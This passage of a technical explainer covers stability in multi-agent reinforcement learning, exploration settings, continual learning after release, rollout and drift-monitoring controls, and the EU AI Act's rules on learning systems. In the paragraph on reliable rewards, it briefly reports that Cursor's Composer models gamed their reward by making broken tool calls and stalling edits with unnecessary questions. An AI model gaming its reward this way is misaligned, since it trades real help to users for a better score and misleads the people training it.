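This helps to explain why earlier results were more pessimistic. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) found cycles and chaos with only two players. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) then studied a closely related learning rule in games with random rewards, where every player affected every other. As the number of players grew, the range of settings in which learning settled on a unique point shrank. Learning often became chaotic when players had opposed interests, while players with shared interests could settle at many different points. In some chaotic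 runs, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, separated the effect of the number of agents from that of the number of neighbours. They simulated up to 200 agents, connecting each pair at random with probability p. In one game at p = 0.05, a temperature below 2 was enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents, which had about 7.5 neighbours each. At p = 0.75, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents, which had about 18 neighbours each. The same pattern appeared when rewards differed between connections, a case their proof does not cover.

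Before training, an operator can try to keep learning stable by limiting which agents affect one another's rewards. For example, if each traffic signal in a grid affects only a few others, adding a distant signal won't necessarily make learning less stable, but rewarding every signal for the whole city's traffic might.

### Lowering temperatures without losing stability

The guaranteed temperatures are often too high for good performance, so Hussain and colleagues propose a central scheme for lowering them:

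1. Set each agent's temperature at its threshold and run learning until the joint policy settles.
2. Calculate how much each agent could gain by always taking its best action while the others keep their current policies.
3. Lower the temperature of the agent with the largest possible gain by a fixed amount.
4. Run learning again and check whether it settles.
5. If it does, store the joint policy and return to step 2. If it doesn't, stop and use the last stored policy.

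At a QRE, an agent's possible gain is

T × (ln x_max − Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ)

where x_max is the probability of its most likely action. If one of two actions earns 1 more than the other, the possible gain is 0.495 at T = 49, 0.38 at T = 2 and 0.12 at T = 0.5. The largest gain of any agent also measures how far the joint policy is from a Nash equilibrium.

The scheme treats learning as settled when the relative difference between the highest and lowest probability of each action over the last 500 updates is below 0.001%. In a five-agent test, the possible gains fell until about 80,000 updates, when the policies failed this check and learning stopped. Hussain and colleagues also ran the scheme for 150,000 updates on 500 random ring games with 15 agents. They concluded that independent learners can get close to a Nash equilibrium this way while remaining stable.

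The scheme belongs in a simulator because it needs a controller with access to every agent's policy and may find the limit of stability only by crossing it. The strict check works only because each agent in these tests learned from exact average rewards. With sampled rewards, probabilities would keep fluctuating by more than 0.001% even near a stable equilibrium.

Below the temperatures at which convergence is guaranteed, there may be several equilibria, and the check covers only the one the agents have reached. An operator should therefore repeat the procedure from different starting policies. An operator who lowers the temperatures too far has to restore the stored policies as well as the old temperatures, because the agents may not return to their earlier behaviour on their own.

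### Why exploration can stop cycles and chaos

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend the analysis to games with several states. Their agents use actor–critic learning, in which a critic estimates action values and an actor adjusts the policy, with an entropy bonus of strength η. The critic learns much faster than the actor, so its estimates are accurate before the policies change noticeably. On average, the agents' preferences then follow

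dz/dt = D(z) − ηz

For every agent and state, z contains the logarithm of each action's probability relative to that of a reference action. D(z) contains the corresponding differences in value, where value includes future rewards. The equation has the same form as the two-action equation above, with η in place of T.

If an action has a constant advantage of 1, its z settles at 1/η. With two actions, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time at η = 0.5 and 99.995% at η = 0.1. Without exploration, z keeps growing. If the advantage later disappears, an agent without exploration keeps its preference, while one with exploration gradually loses it, with 37% remaining after a time of 1/η.

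This forgetting determines whether policies can settle at a fully mixed equilibrium, where every action has a positive probability. Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration, learning may stretch and bend a set of nearby starting policies but preserves its volume, provided each region is suitably weighted. The weights stay between fixed positive limits, so the set can't shrink to a point, and no fully mixed equilibrium can attract all the policies near it. Agents can still settle on always taking particular actions, because those policies are infinitely far away when measured in z.

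Exploration removes the obstacle because the term −ηz pulls the policies in the cloud closer together. An equilibrium is stable when η exceeds the fastest rate at which the agents' reactions to one another amplify a small deviation. In the avenue game, these reactions amplify a deviation from the even split at a rate of 5, so that equilibrium becomes stable when η exceeds 5.

Geng and colleagues tested this on a version of matching pennies with two states. In one state, the first player wins if the choices match, and in the other, the second player does. The state changes whenever the first player chooses heads. Without exploration, policies moved in closed cycles when players valued only immediate rewards (discount factor γ = 0). At γ = 0.95, they became chaotic, and predicted paths separated over time even when their starting probabilities differed by only 0.001. With exploration at η =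 0.1, the chaos disappeared for every discount factor they tested. At γ = 0.95, policies from all ten random starting points then approached the equilibrium where both players choose heads and tails with equal probability.

A high discount factor does not cause chaos in every game. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested ordinary matching pennies using agent-level stability measures, raising the discount factor suppressed cycling. The two-state version differs because a player's choice also determines which game comes next.

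Exploration can also decide which equilibrium the agents reach. In a second test, two players in a prosperous environment each chose whether to cooperate, at a cost of 1 to themselves and a benefit of 5 to the other. Any defection moved them to a degraded environment where both earned nothing. They had a 5% chance of leaving it at each step. Solving the equilibrium equation for these payoffs at γ = 0.9 gives the following stable outcomes:

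| Exploration strength η | How often each player cooperates in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost always, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | Almost always |
| 3 | 52% or almost always, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

At an exploration level of η = 0.5, players that start out strongly preferring to defect keep defecting, while about half of starting policies lead to cooperation. More exploration makes defectors cooperate more often by chance, which helps preserve the prosperous environment and makes further cooperation worthwhile. Between about η = 0.9 and η = 2.0, cooperation is the only stable outcome. With still more exploration, players may defect so often at random that deliberate cooperation no longer protects the environment.

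### How a small change in exploration can cause an abrupt shift

An equilibrium usually moves gradually as exploration changes, but at certain settings it disappears and the agents move to a different one. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show this in the stag hunt. Each of two agents chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare alone:

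| First agent's reward | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 2 | 1.5 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 3p and hunting hare earns 1.5 + 0.5p. Stag is therefore better only if p is above 0.6. When both agents use the same policy, a QRE has to satisfy

2.5p − 1.5 = T ln[p/(1 − p)]

The solutions at different temperatures are:

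| Temperature | p if the agents start near stag | p if they start near hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.30 | 94.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.35 | 88.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.36 | 85.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.37 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The stag equilibrium disappears at a temperature T of about 0.363. If an operator raises T from 0.36 to 0.37, stag hunting therefore falls from 85% to 2% as learning continues, and the average reward per agent drops from 2.46 to 1.48. Returning T to 0.36 doesn't undo this, because the hare equilibrium is also stable there. If exploration then falls to zero, each agent gets 1.5 instead of the 3 it could have had.

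Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a stag hunt in which they raised exploration from a low level and then lowered it to zero. The agents switched from stag to hare and did not switch back. In this game, enough exploration by one agent has the same effect, whatever the other does. Both agents end up at the hare equilibrium, which is safer because hare earns 1.75 on average against a partner who chooses each action half the time, while stag earns 1.5.

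Exploration improves the result if the safer equilibrium is also the better one. In another of their games, the same procedure moved agents from a reward of 1 each to rewards of 1.5 and 1.8. If the agents prefer different equilibria, the outcome depends on when and how much each agent explores. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a period of exploration can improve or worsen the result by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

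This shows a weakness of starting from a temperature that guarantees convergence. In the stag hunt, the influence bound is 3, so the guarantee applies above T = 3. Agents that start there and cool slowly will follow the only equilibrium at that temperature as it shifts towards hunting hare. Their behaviour stays stable and reaches a Nash equilibrium, but they earn half of what they could. An operator who already knows a good joint policy should start from that policy at a low temperature.

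The cooperation game above has similar jumps. If η rises past about 4.7, cooperation in the prosperous state falls from 98% to 51%. To make the players cooperate reliably again, the operator has to reduce η below about 2.0.

### Why exploration can both disturb and stabilise learning

In the equations above, exploration only pulls agents away from extreme policies, which can damp cycles. It has no other effect because the equations contain no random draws, and each agent learns from the exact average of its rewards over everything the others might do. These results therefore don't contradict the alter-exploration problem, in which the agents' exploration destroys good policies.

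In a running system, an agent learns from the actions its neighbours happen to take. If the other signal on the avenue chooses eastbound 95% of the time, each eastbound choice gives a signal a reward of 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If a higher temperature reduces that share to 70%, the standard deviation rises to 4.6. The higher temperature strengthens the pull towards an even split, but it also roughly doubles the noise in the neighbour's rewards. Averaging more samples before each update reduces the noise without weakening the pull.

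When a partner explores more in the stag hunt, hunting stag earns less on average, so switching to hare is a correct response to the partner's current behaviour. As with a shadowed equilibrium, more data can't correct this, because the average itself has changed.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed how sampling noise affects Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size (the number of interactions per update), so four times as much data halves it. Jumps between two stable equilibria become exponentially rarer as the batch grows. In a stag hunt where both agents started by defecting, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner. Noise can therefore move agents out of good equilibria as well as poor ones.

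Too little exploration can even create a stable pattern that isn't a real equilibrium. Geng and colleagues show this in a one-state game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. Defection always pays more, but agents with optimistic starting estimates can keep cooperating if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, this happens at any exploration rate below 0.55. At ε = 0.05, the agents cooperate on about 97% of steps. Whenever defection becomes the top-rated action, both agents start defecting and its estimate quickly falls below that of cooperation, so they return to cooperating. More exploration removes the pattern by letting the agents estimate both actions more evenly. A joint policy that looks settled at a low exploration rate may therefore depend on errors that would disappear with more exploration.

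### When learning steps are too large

The equations also assume that policies change very little at each update. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies a large population of drivers who choose between two routes and adjust their choices after each round. A route takes longer as more drivers use it. The share of drivers on each route converges to an equilibrium if the adjustments are small enough. With larger adjustments, too many drivers leave the slow route at once and the other route becomes slow.

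If x is the share on the first route, b its equilibrium share and z = ln[x/(1 − x)], each update is

new z = (1 − σ)z − a(x − b)

The step size a grows with the learning rate and the amount of traffic. The memory loss σ weakens old preferences at each update, much as an entropy bonus does. With b = 0.4 and no memory loss, the equilibrium is stable when a is below 8.3. At a = 10, the share on the first route alternates between 69% and 11%, and at much larger values of a, the share becomes chaotic.

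With memory loss at σ = 0.5, the same system never becomes chaotic, but it still alternates between two values if the steps are large enough. More damping therefore can't replace a sufficiently small learning rate. An operator who keeps the same settings as traffic grows may also cross the limit, because the parameter a grows with traffic.

### From small games to deep networks

The convergence thresholds of Hussain and colleagues and of Leonte and colleagues apply to games with one state, and both groups leave games with changing states to future work. A traffic signal's actions affect the queues it will face later, so multiplying its influence bound by its number of neighbours gives only a rough guide to a safe temperature.

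The stochastic-game analysis by Geng and colleagues allows the state to change, but it assumes that each policy has a separate probability for every action in every state and that the critic has caught up with the current policies. In their matching-pennies simulation, the critic's learning rate was 0.01 and the actor's was 10⁻⁷. At one update every five seconds, one unit of time in their equation would last about 19 months. Practical systems have to learn much faster. Even at this slow rate, small differences grew in the chaotic case until the simulated policies diverged from the predicted ones.

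Deep networks also break the assumption that each state has its own preferences, and this is one source of policy churn. An entropy bonus still discourages extreme policies, but the network may not follow the path the equation predicts.

The strongest theoretical support for extending the idea comes from two-player games. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method can approach a regularised Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that the best policy found during training approaches the equilibrium, but the latest one may not. An operator who relies on such a result therefore needs a way to identify and keep the best policy.

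Experiments with deep networks are encouraging for the same kind of game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared methods over more than 7,000 training runs and calculated exactly how much an opponent could exploit the resulting policies in five large games. More elaborate methods based on game theory did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The results show that simple methods can learn policies that are hard to exploit, but the study didn't test whether the temperature thresholds hold for deep networks.

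There is less evidence for games with more than two players. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports PPO experiments on a four-player card game. Without an entropy bonus, the policy became steadily less random during training. A moderate bonus weight of 0.05 gave the best final performance, and stronger bonuses did worse. This fits the finding that an intermediate amount of exploration can work best, but the experiment measured playing strength, not whether the joint policy settled.

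*Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) extends single-agent convergence arguments to independent Q-learners that control traffic signals. Each signal chooses a green time of 10, 20 or 30 seconds and learns from the average occupancy of lanes at its own and neighbouring junctions. The proof needs the same conditions as for a single agent, including a learning rate that decays over time, so it doesn't cover a signal that keeps a constant rate to follow changing traffic.

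For a deep system, an operator therefore has to test stability directly. The following changes, made one at a time in a simulator, help to identify why a joint policy keeps moving or why runs end differently:

| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | Oscillation disappears | Learning steps were too large |
| Use four times as much data per update | Random fluctuations roughly halve | Sampling noise |
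| Slightly increase the entropy bonus | A regular cycle dies out | Too little damping |
| Start from several different joint policies | Runs settle at different points | Several stable equilibria |
| Raise exploration, then restore the old setting | The old behaviour doesn't return | The agents have moved to another equilibrium |

These tests need long runs. Sanders and colleagues observed policies that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, especially when players had long memories and weakly aligned interests.

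## Deciding what may keep learning and exploring after release

Before releasing a group of trained agents, an operator has to decide which of them may keep learning. Whether they may keep exploring is a separate decision. There are four main choices for learning:

| Choice | What learning can change for a user | When |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all agents | Nothing | Never |
| Freeze some agents | The other agents' policies, and through them the service near frozen agents | At any update |
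| Update in tested batches | The whole joint policy | On dates the operator chooses |
| Learn continuously | The whole joint policy | At any step |

A fully frozen system is the easiest to test, because users get exactly the joint policy that passed the tests. However, it can't learn from a new lane or a closed bridge. Batch updates let it learn from such changes, but only after a delay.

Freezing some agents makes learning easier for the rest, because fewer of their neighbours' policies change. On the 3×3 grid, for example, an operator could let the centre and corner signals learn while the other four stay frozen, then swap the two groups. No signal would learn at the same time as an immediate neighbour, although queues from further away could still disturb it.

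### Why a frozen agent's service can still change

Suppose three traffic signals stand in a row on an avenue. The first is frozen and always favours eastbound traffic. The middle one keeps learning, and gets a reward of 10 for matching the first signal and 15 for matching the third. At first, all three favour eastbound traffic. Then a new car park changes the traffic at the third signal, which switches to favouring westbound. The middle signal can no longer match both, so it learns to favour westbound for the larger reward. Drivers who used to pass the first two signals without stopping now have to wait, although the first signal's policy hasn't changed since release.

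A frozen signal's actions can change too, because its fixed policy still responds to traffic. Suppose it gives the avenue a green whenever it detects a long queue there, which happens on 60% of steps. If a neighbouring signal learns to hold cars back and long queues become half as common, the frozen signal will give these greens on only 30% of steps.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with the same problem. One system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The supplier of the first system updates it, which makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

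Freezing an agent therefore protects its users only if the operator also freezes the other agents that affect those users. Otherwise, the operator has to monitor waiting times and other outcomes at the frozen agents as closely as at the learning ones.

### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues limit their case for continuous learning to what they call "measurable deployment", in which an agent can't reach the best possible policy but still receives a reward that measures how well it is doing.

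The argument for continued learning is that the real world is usually too complex for an agent to represent fully, and training ends before the agent has seen everything. Behdin and colleagues accept some exceptions, such as a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn. City traffic is not an exception, but an operator may not need the best policy. If a fixed policy keeps waits acceptably short, a small improvement may not justify the risk of further changes.

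The next premise is that the world keeps changing after release. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change: the agent's own actions, outside conditions, the goals people set, and situations that never came up in training. A traffic signal controller could face all four. For example, drivers may change routes because of its timings, and the city may give buses priority.

In a group, each agent's environment also changes because the other agents are learning. This is a weak reason for every agent to keep learning, because that change would end if they all stopped. An operator should therefore measure how quickly performance declines when all the agents are frozen. Measuring the decline of one frozen agent while its partners keep learning would exaggerate the need to learn.

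The argument also requires a reward that stays reliable after release. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt learning, and they limit their claim to cases where the reward is reliable. But a reward can also become misleading because the agent learns to exploit it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for how often programmers accepted its suggestions, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. Cursor had a similar problem with Composer, a coding agent that it trains on live use. A summary of Cursor's account on daily.dev reports that models learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

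Behdin and colleagues conclude from these premises that the best agent never stops learning. They cite an experiment in which the environment kept switching and a Q-learner with a constant learning rate beat one that converged. In their own test, a fixed policy failed to control a pendulum as its joint gradually rusted and friction increased, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

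This conclusion applies to the best possible learner, but an operator's actual learner may do worse than a frozen policy. Behdin and colleagues themselves mention a study in which RMSProp and Adam, two of the most common training algorithms, proved unsuitable for adapting step sizes in a simple continual task. Their argument also doesn't cover the extra difficulties of a group, where one agent's update can make another's policy worse.

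The main objection to letting agents keep learning after release is that their behaviour becomes harder to predict. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release and record how it fails, but they can't test a policy that the agents haven't learned yet. Tests before release can only show how the learning rule behaves under the conditions the operator thought to simulate. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also become unsafe as the world changes, or need people to step in, which has its own risks. This is a fair point about policies that nobody updates, but it doesn't solve the testing problem.

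Batch updates avoid much of this difficulty. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but object that letting people decide when it happens limits the agent to what those people know. For a service with many users, human control over when the agent changes is more of an advantage than a drawback. Continuous learning is worth its extra risk mainly when conditions change faster than an operator can test a new version, and when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

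### Lyft's driver matching

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's program as the first documented ride-hailing matching system that learns while it operates. Earlier systems learned from historical data and then used the same estimates for perhaps a week. Lyft began the project in early 2020, when the pandemic made demand and driver supply much harder to predict.

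The program estimates how much a driver in a given place at a given time will earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds, it collects the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, the value of a match is

fare + value of destination − value of current location

Suppose a driver is in an area worth $100. A $20 trip to an area worth $90 has a value of $10. A $15 trip to an area worth $110 has a value of $25, so the program ranks it higher despite the lower fare. After each match, the program adjusts its estimate for the driver's starting point, much as Q-learning does. When demand rose and drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the estimates rose above the previous week's, then returned to similar levels a few days later.

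Lyft compared the new program with its previous method in live tests across its markets. The share of requests for which it could not find a driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. The share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Some of these gains may come from taking drivers' future earnings into account, which the old method did not do, rather than from learning after release. Isolating the benefit of continual learning would require comparing the program with a frozen copy of itself, and the paper reports no such test.

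The engineers also kept the learning part simple and decided against a deep network because it would not have been transparent enough for such a critical system. Even so, an early version recommended a significant number of poor matches because it left out some details of how the marketplace works.

### Cursor's code completion

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

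0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor replaces the model within two hours. At the stated volume, each version handles about 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit to users was fewer unwanted suggestions.

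Composer's updates are closer to tested batches. Cursor says that producing a new version takes about five hours, including standard tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. Even frequent updates can therefore be tested before release.

Lyft's paper models each driver as an agent, but all drivers share one set of value estimates and a central program chooses every match. Cursor Tab is a single model with many users. Both show that a system can learn usefully after release, but because neither consists of many agents that learn separately, they don't show that separate learners will remain stable together.

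There seems to be no well-documented public system in which many agents keep learning separately after release. Competing petrol stations that use pricing software may be the closest case, but the German data discussed earlier don't show whether that software learned from live results. For now, updating separate learners in tested batches is the more cautious choice.

### Limiting exploration and updates

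If an operator allows learning or exploration after release, the first control is an exploration budget for the whole system. Suppose the budget for a grid of nine signals allows exploration by any of them on at most 5% of steps. Each signal's ε can then be about 0.0057, which gives about 37 random draws an hour across the grid. If the city adds nine more signals with the same ε, the share of steps with exploration rises from 5% to 9.75%, so the operator has to recalculate ε whenever the system grows.

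A hard limit of 50 draws an hour protects against mistakes in the settings. The average is 37 an hour, and normal variation brings the count to 50 in only about two hours out of a hundred. If someone enters 0.57 instead of 0.0057, the grid reaches 50 draws in less than a minute, and the program can then switch exploration off.

The next control is a list of situations in which agents must not explore. For traffic signals, these could include an approaching ambulance, a queue about to block another junction, and a broken detector. The ban should cover every signal that could affect the situation. If only the signal nearest the ambulance stops exploring, the next signal can still create a queue in the ambulance's path.

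If agents are banned from exploring in certain situations, such as when an ambulance arrives at a traffic signal, they learn little about alternative actions there, so the operator has to test those alternatives in a simulator. The ban also doesn't keep the greedy policy fixed, because further learning updates can change how the signal responds to an ambulance, an effect called policy churn. If the response must never change, engineers should program it as a fixed rule outside the learning system.

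The third control limits the size of updates. Before a new joint policy takes effect, a program compares it with both the current version and the released one on stored test situations. For example, the operator could allow a total variation distance of 0.02 per update and 0.1 from the released version. Five updates of 0.02 in the same direction would reach the overall limit. Learning would then stop until the operator tests the current version and approves it as the new reference.

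### Introducing changes and reversing them

A staged release begins with the new policy running alongside the old one without controlling anything. This reveals obvious errors, but it can't show how other agents or drivers would respond. The operator then lets the new policy control a small area and expands that area if the results are good.

The test area should include whole groups of agents that affect one another. In a large street grid, a 3×3 block of traffic signals has 12 links between its own signals and 12 to signals outside. Half of its links therefore connect the new policy to the old one, so the test mostly measures how well the two versions work together. In a 10×10 block, only 18% of the links connect the two policies. A single avenue or an isolated district may be a better place to start than a block in the city centre.

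Behdin and colleagues recommend changing the rewards, observations or conditions during development to see whether the system can adapt. For a group of agents, the operator can also test what happens when one agent fails or returns to an old policy while the others continue.

An ordinary A/B test, which assigns users to two versions at random, doesn't work well when the versions share the same roads or drivers. As Azagirre and colleagues explain, if Lyft's new program had served half the riders, it would have changed where drivers were available for all riders. Lyft therefore used switchback tests, which alternate between two versions for everyone in a region.

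In a simplified form of their design, the new method runs in one of two consecutive hours, chosen at random, and the old method runs in the other. The following week, the two methods swap hours. Each region has its own random schedule, and the analysts discard data from around each switch.

The effects of a switch can take hours to settle. Most of Lyft's measures took two to three hours, so the company needed test periods of more than four hours. If analysts discard the first three hours, an eight-hour period leaves five hours of usable data. But a week contains only 21 eight-hour periods per region, compared with 168 one-hour periods, so the test has to run for longer.

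When agents learn separately, the operator should freeze learning during a switchback test, which alternates between two policies. Otherwise, agents learn from partners whose policies keep switching, and the versions change while the operator compares them. The short test periods can't reveal problems that develop over weeks, such as drivers gradually changing their routes. A longer trial in a whole district is better for finding these.

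The last control is to roll back all agents together. Suppose two signals on the avenue have switched from eastbound to westbound, and the operator restores the old policy at only one. The signals no longer match, and their score drops from 10 to 0. A complete backup includes every agent's policy, value estimates, exploration settings and stored experience. If the agents keep the experience that led to the problem, they may learn the same behaviour again.

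The operator should decide in advance what triggers a rollback and practise rolling back in a simulator. Restoring the earlier software doesn't immediately undo changes in queues and drivers' habits, so the service may take hours or days to recover even after a successful rollback. Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping a fallback policy ready. For traffic signals, this could be a fixed timetable that doesn't depend on the learning system.

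### Telling exploration from drift

An unexpected action may be ordinary exploration or a sign that the policy has changed. The number of such actions helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a signal has five actions and explores with ε = 0.01. Allowing for random draws that pick the greedy action, it deviates from its greedy policy with probability

0.01 × 4/5 = 0.008

In 10,000 decisions, the expected number of deviations is 80, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.008 × 0.992), or about 9. Counts between about 62 and 98 are normal. A count of 130 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce it less than once in a million sets of 10,000 decisions, so it almost certainly has another cause.

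To detect behaviour changes caused by learning, the operator needs two counts. The first counts actions that differ from the agent's greedy choice at that moment, and the second counts actions that differ from what the released policy would have chosen in the same situation. If learning has changed the greedy policy, only the second count rises.

| Deviations from current greedy policy | Deviations from released greedy policy | Likely explanation |
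|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | Normal exploration |
| 80 | 130 | Policy drift |
| 130 | 130 | A wrong exploration setting, or a fault in carrying out actions |

The size of the excess shows how far the policy has drifted. When the greedy action has changed, the agent almost always deviates from the released policy, so fifty extra deviations mean that the greedy action has changed in situations that make up about 0.5% of its decisions. If the first count is also 130, the agent may be exploring at a rate of about 0.016 instead of 0.01.

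The expected number of deviations has to reflect the other controls. If the operator bans exploration in situations that make up 30% of decisions, the signal should deviate 56 times instead of 80. An unusually low count also needs checking, because exploration may have stopped working.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. A traffic signal makes ten thousand decisions in about 14 hours. If each of nine signals triggers an alarm when it deviates at least 107 times in that period, normal exploration will cause about one false alarm a month. That is few enough to investigate, but a city with a thousand signals would need a higher threshold.

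After an alarm, the operator should first save and freeze the current joint policy so that it doesn't change during the investigation, then pause exploration. If the strange actions stop at once, random exploration was probably causing them. If they continue, the greedy policy or the traffic may have changed.

To find out whether a change in service comes from a change in policy, the operator gives the released and current policies the same stored observations, with exploration off, and compares their choices. For agents that choose by softmax, the operator compares action probabilities instead. If the policies agree on every stored situation but the service has changed, the operator next checks the traffic, the detectors and any agents outside the operator's control.

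If several agents have changed, the operator can simulate the current joint policy and restore one agent's released version at a time. An improvement suggests which agent's change matters most. But if two agents have changed together, restoring only one may make the service worse, as on the avenue, so the operator also needs to test neighbouring agents in pairs or groups.

### What EU law requires of systems that keep learning

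The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components used in managing road traffic. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Schnurr explains is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects either the system's compliance with the requirements or its intended purpose.

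Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. A provider therefore can't avoid reassessment just by stating that the system will learn. Schnurr notes that changes also have to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

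For a group of traffic signals, the documentation could state the maximum exploration rate, the situations where exploration is banned, how far the policy may move from the released version, and acceptable ranges for waiting times. Broader limits allow more learning without a new assessment, but they are harder to test because the provider has to show that everything within them is acceptable.

The Act's approach fits groups of agents less well. In Schnurr's hospital example, the update to the first system is probably not a substantial modification, because it follows a plan declared in advance, but it may still make the whole set of systems riskier. The overall risk could also rise if different companies supply neighbouring signals, even if each one stays within its own limits. Schnurr considers it an open question how to apply the rules when risks come from several systems interacting.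 According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk cover connected systems that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. As of June 2026, guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation.

The application dates changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August 2026:

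| Type of high-risk system | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43. In practice, though, the article's provision on learning will matter only once the requirements checked in a conformity assessment start to apply.

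Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as a high-risk signal system built for a city, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment, so it may have no documented limits for judging whether its learning counts as a significant change.

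Not every learning traffic signal will be high-risk. The new regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as making a service more efficient, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A program that only chooses which direction gets a green light, while separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights, might qualify for the exclusion. But if its mistakes could trap ambulances in queues, the provider would find it harder to show that the exclusion applies.

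AI in machinery, which could include warehouse robots, will mostly come under the EU's separate machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to those rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but Schnurr points out that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems, under its own conditions. Once the rules apply, a city should therefore check these conditions before trying a new high-risk signal controller on real drivers.
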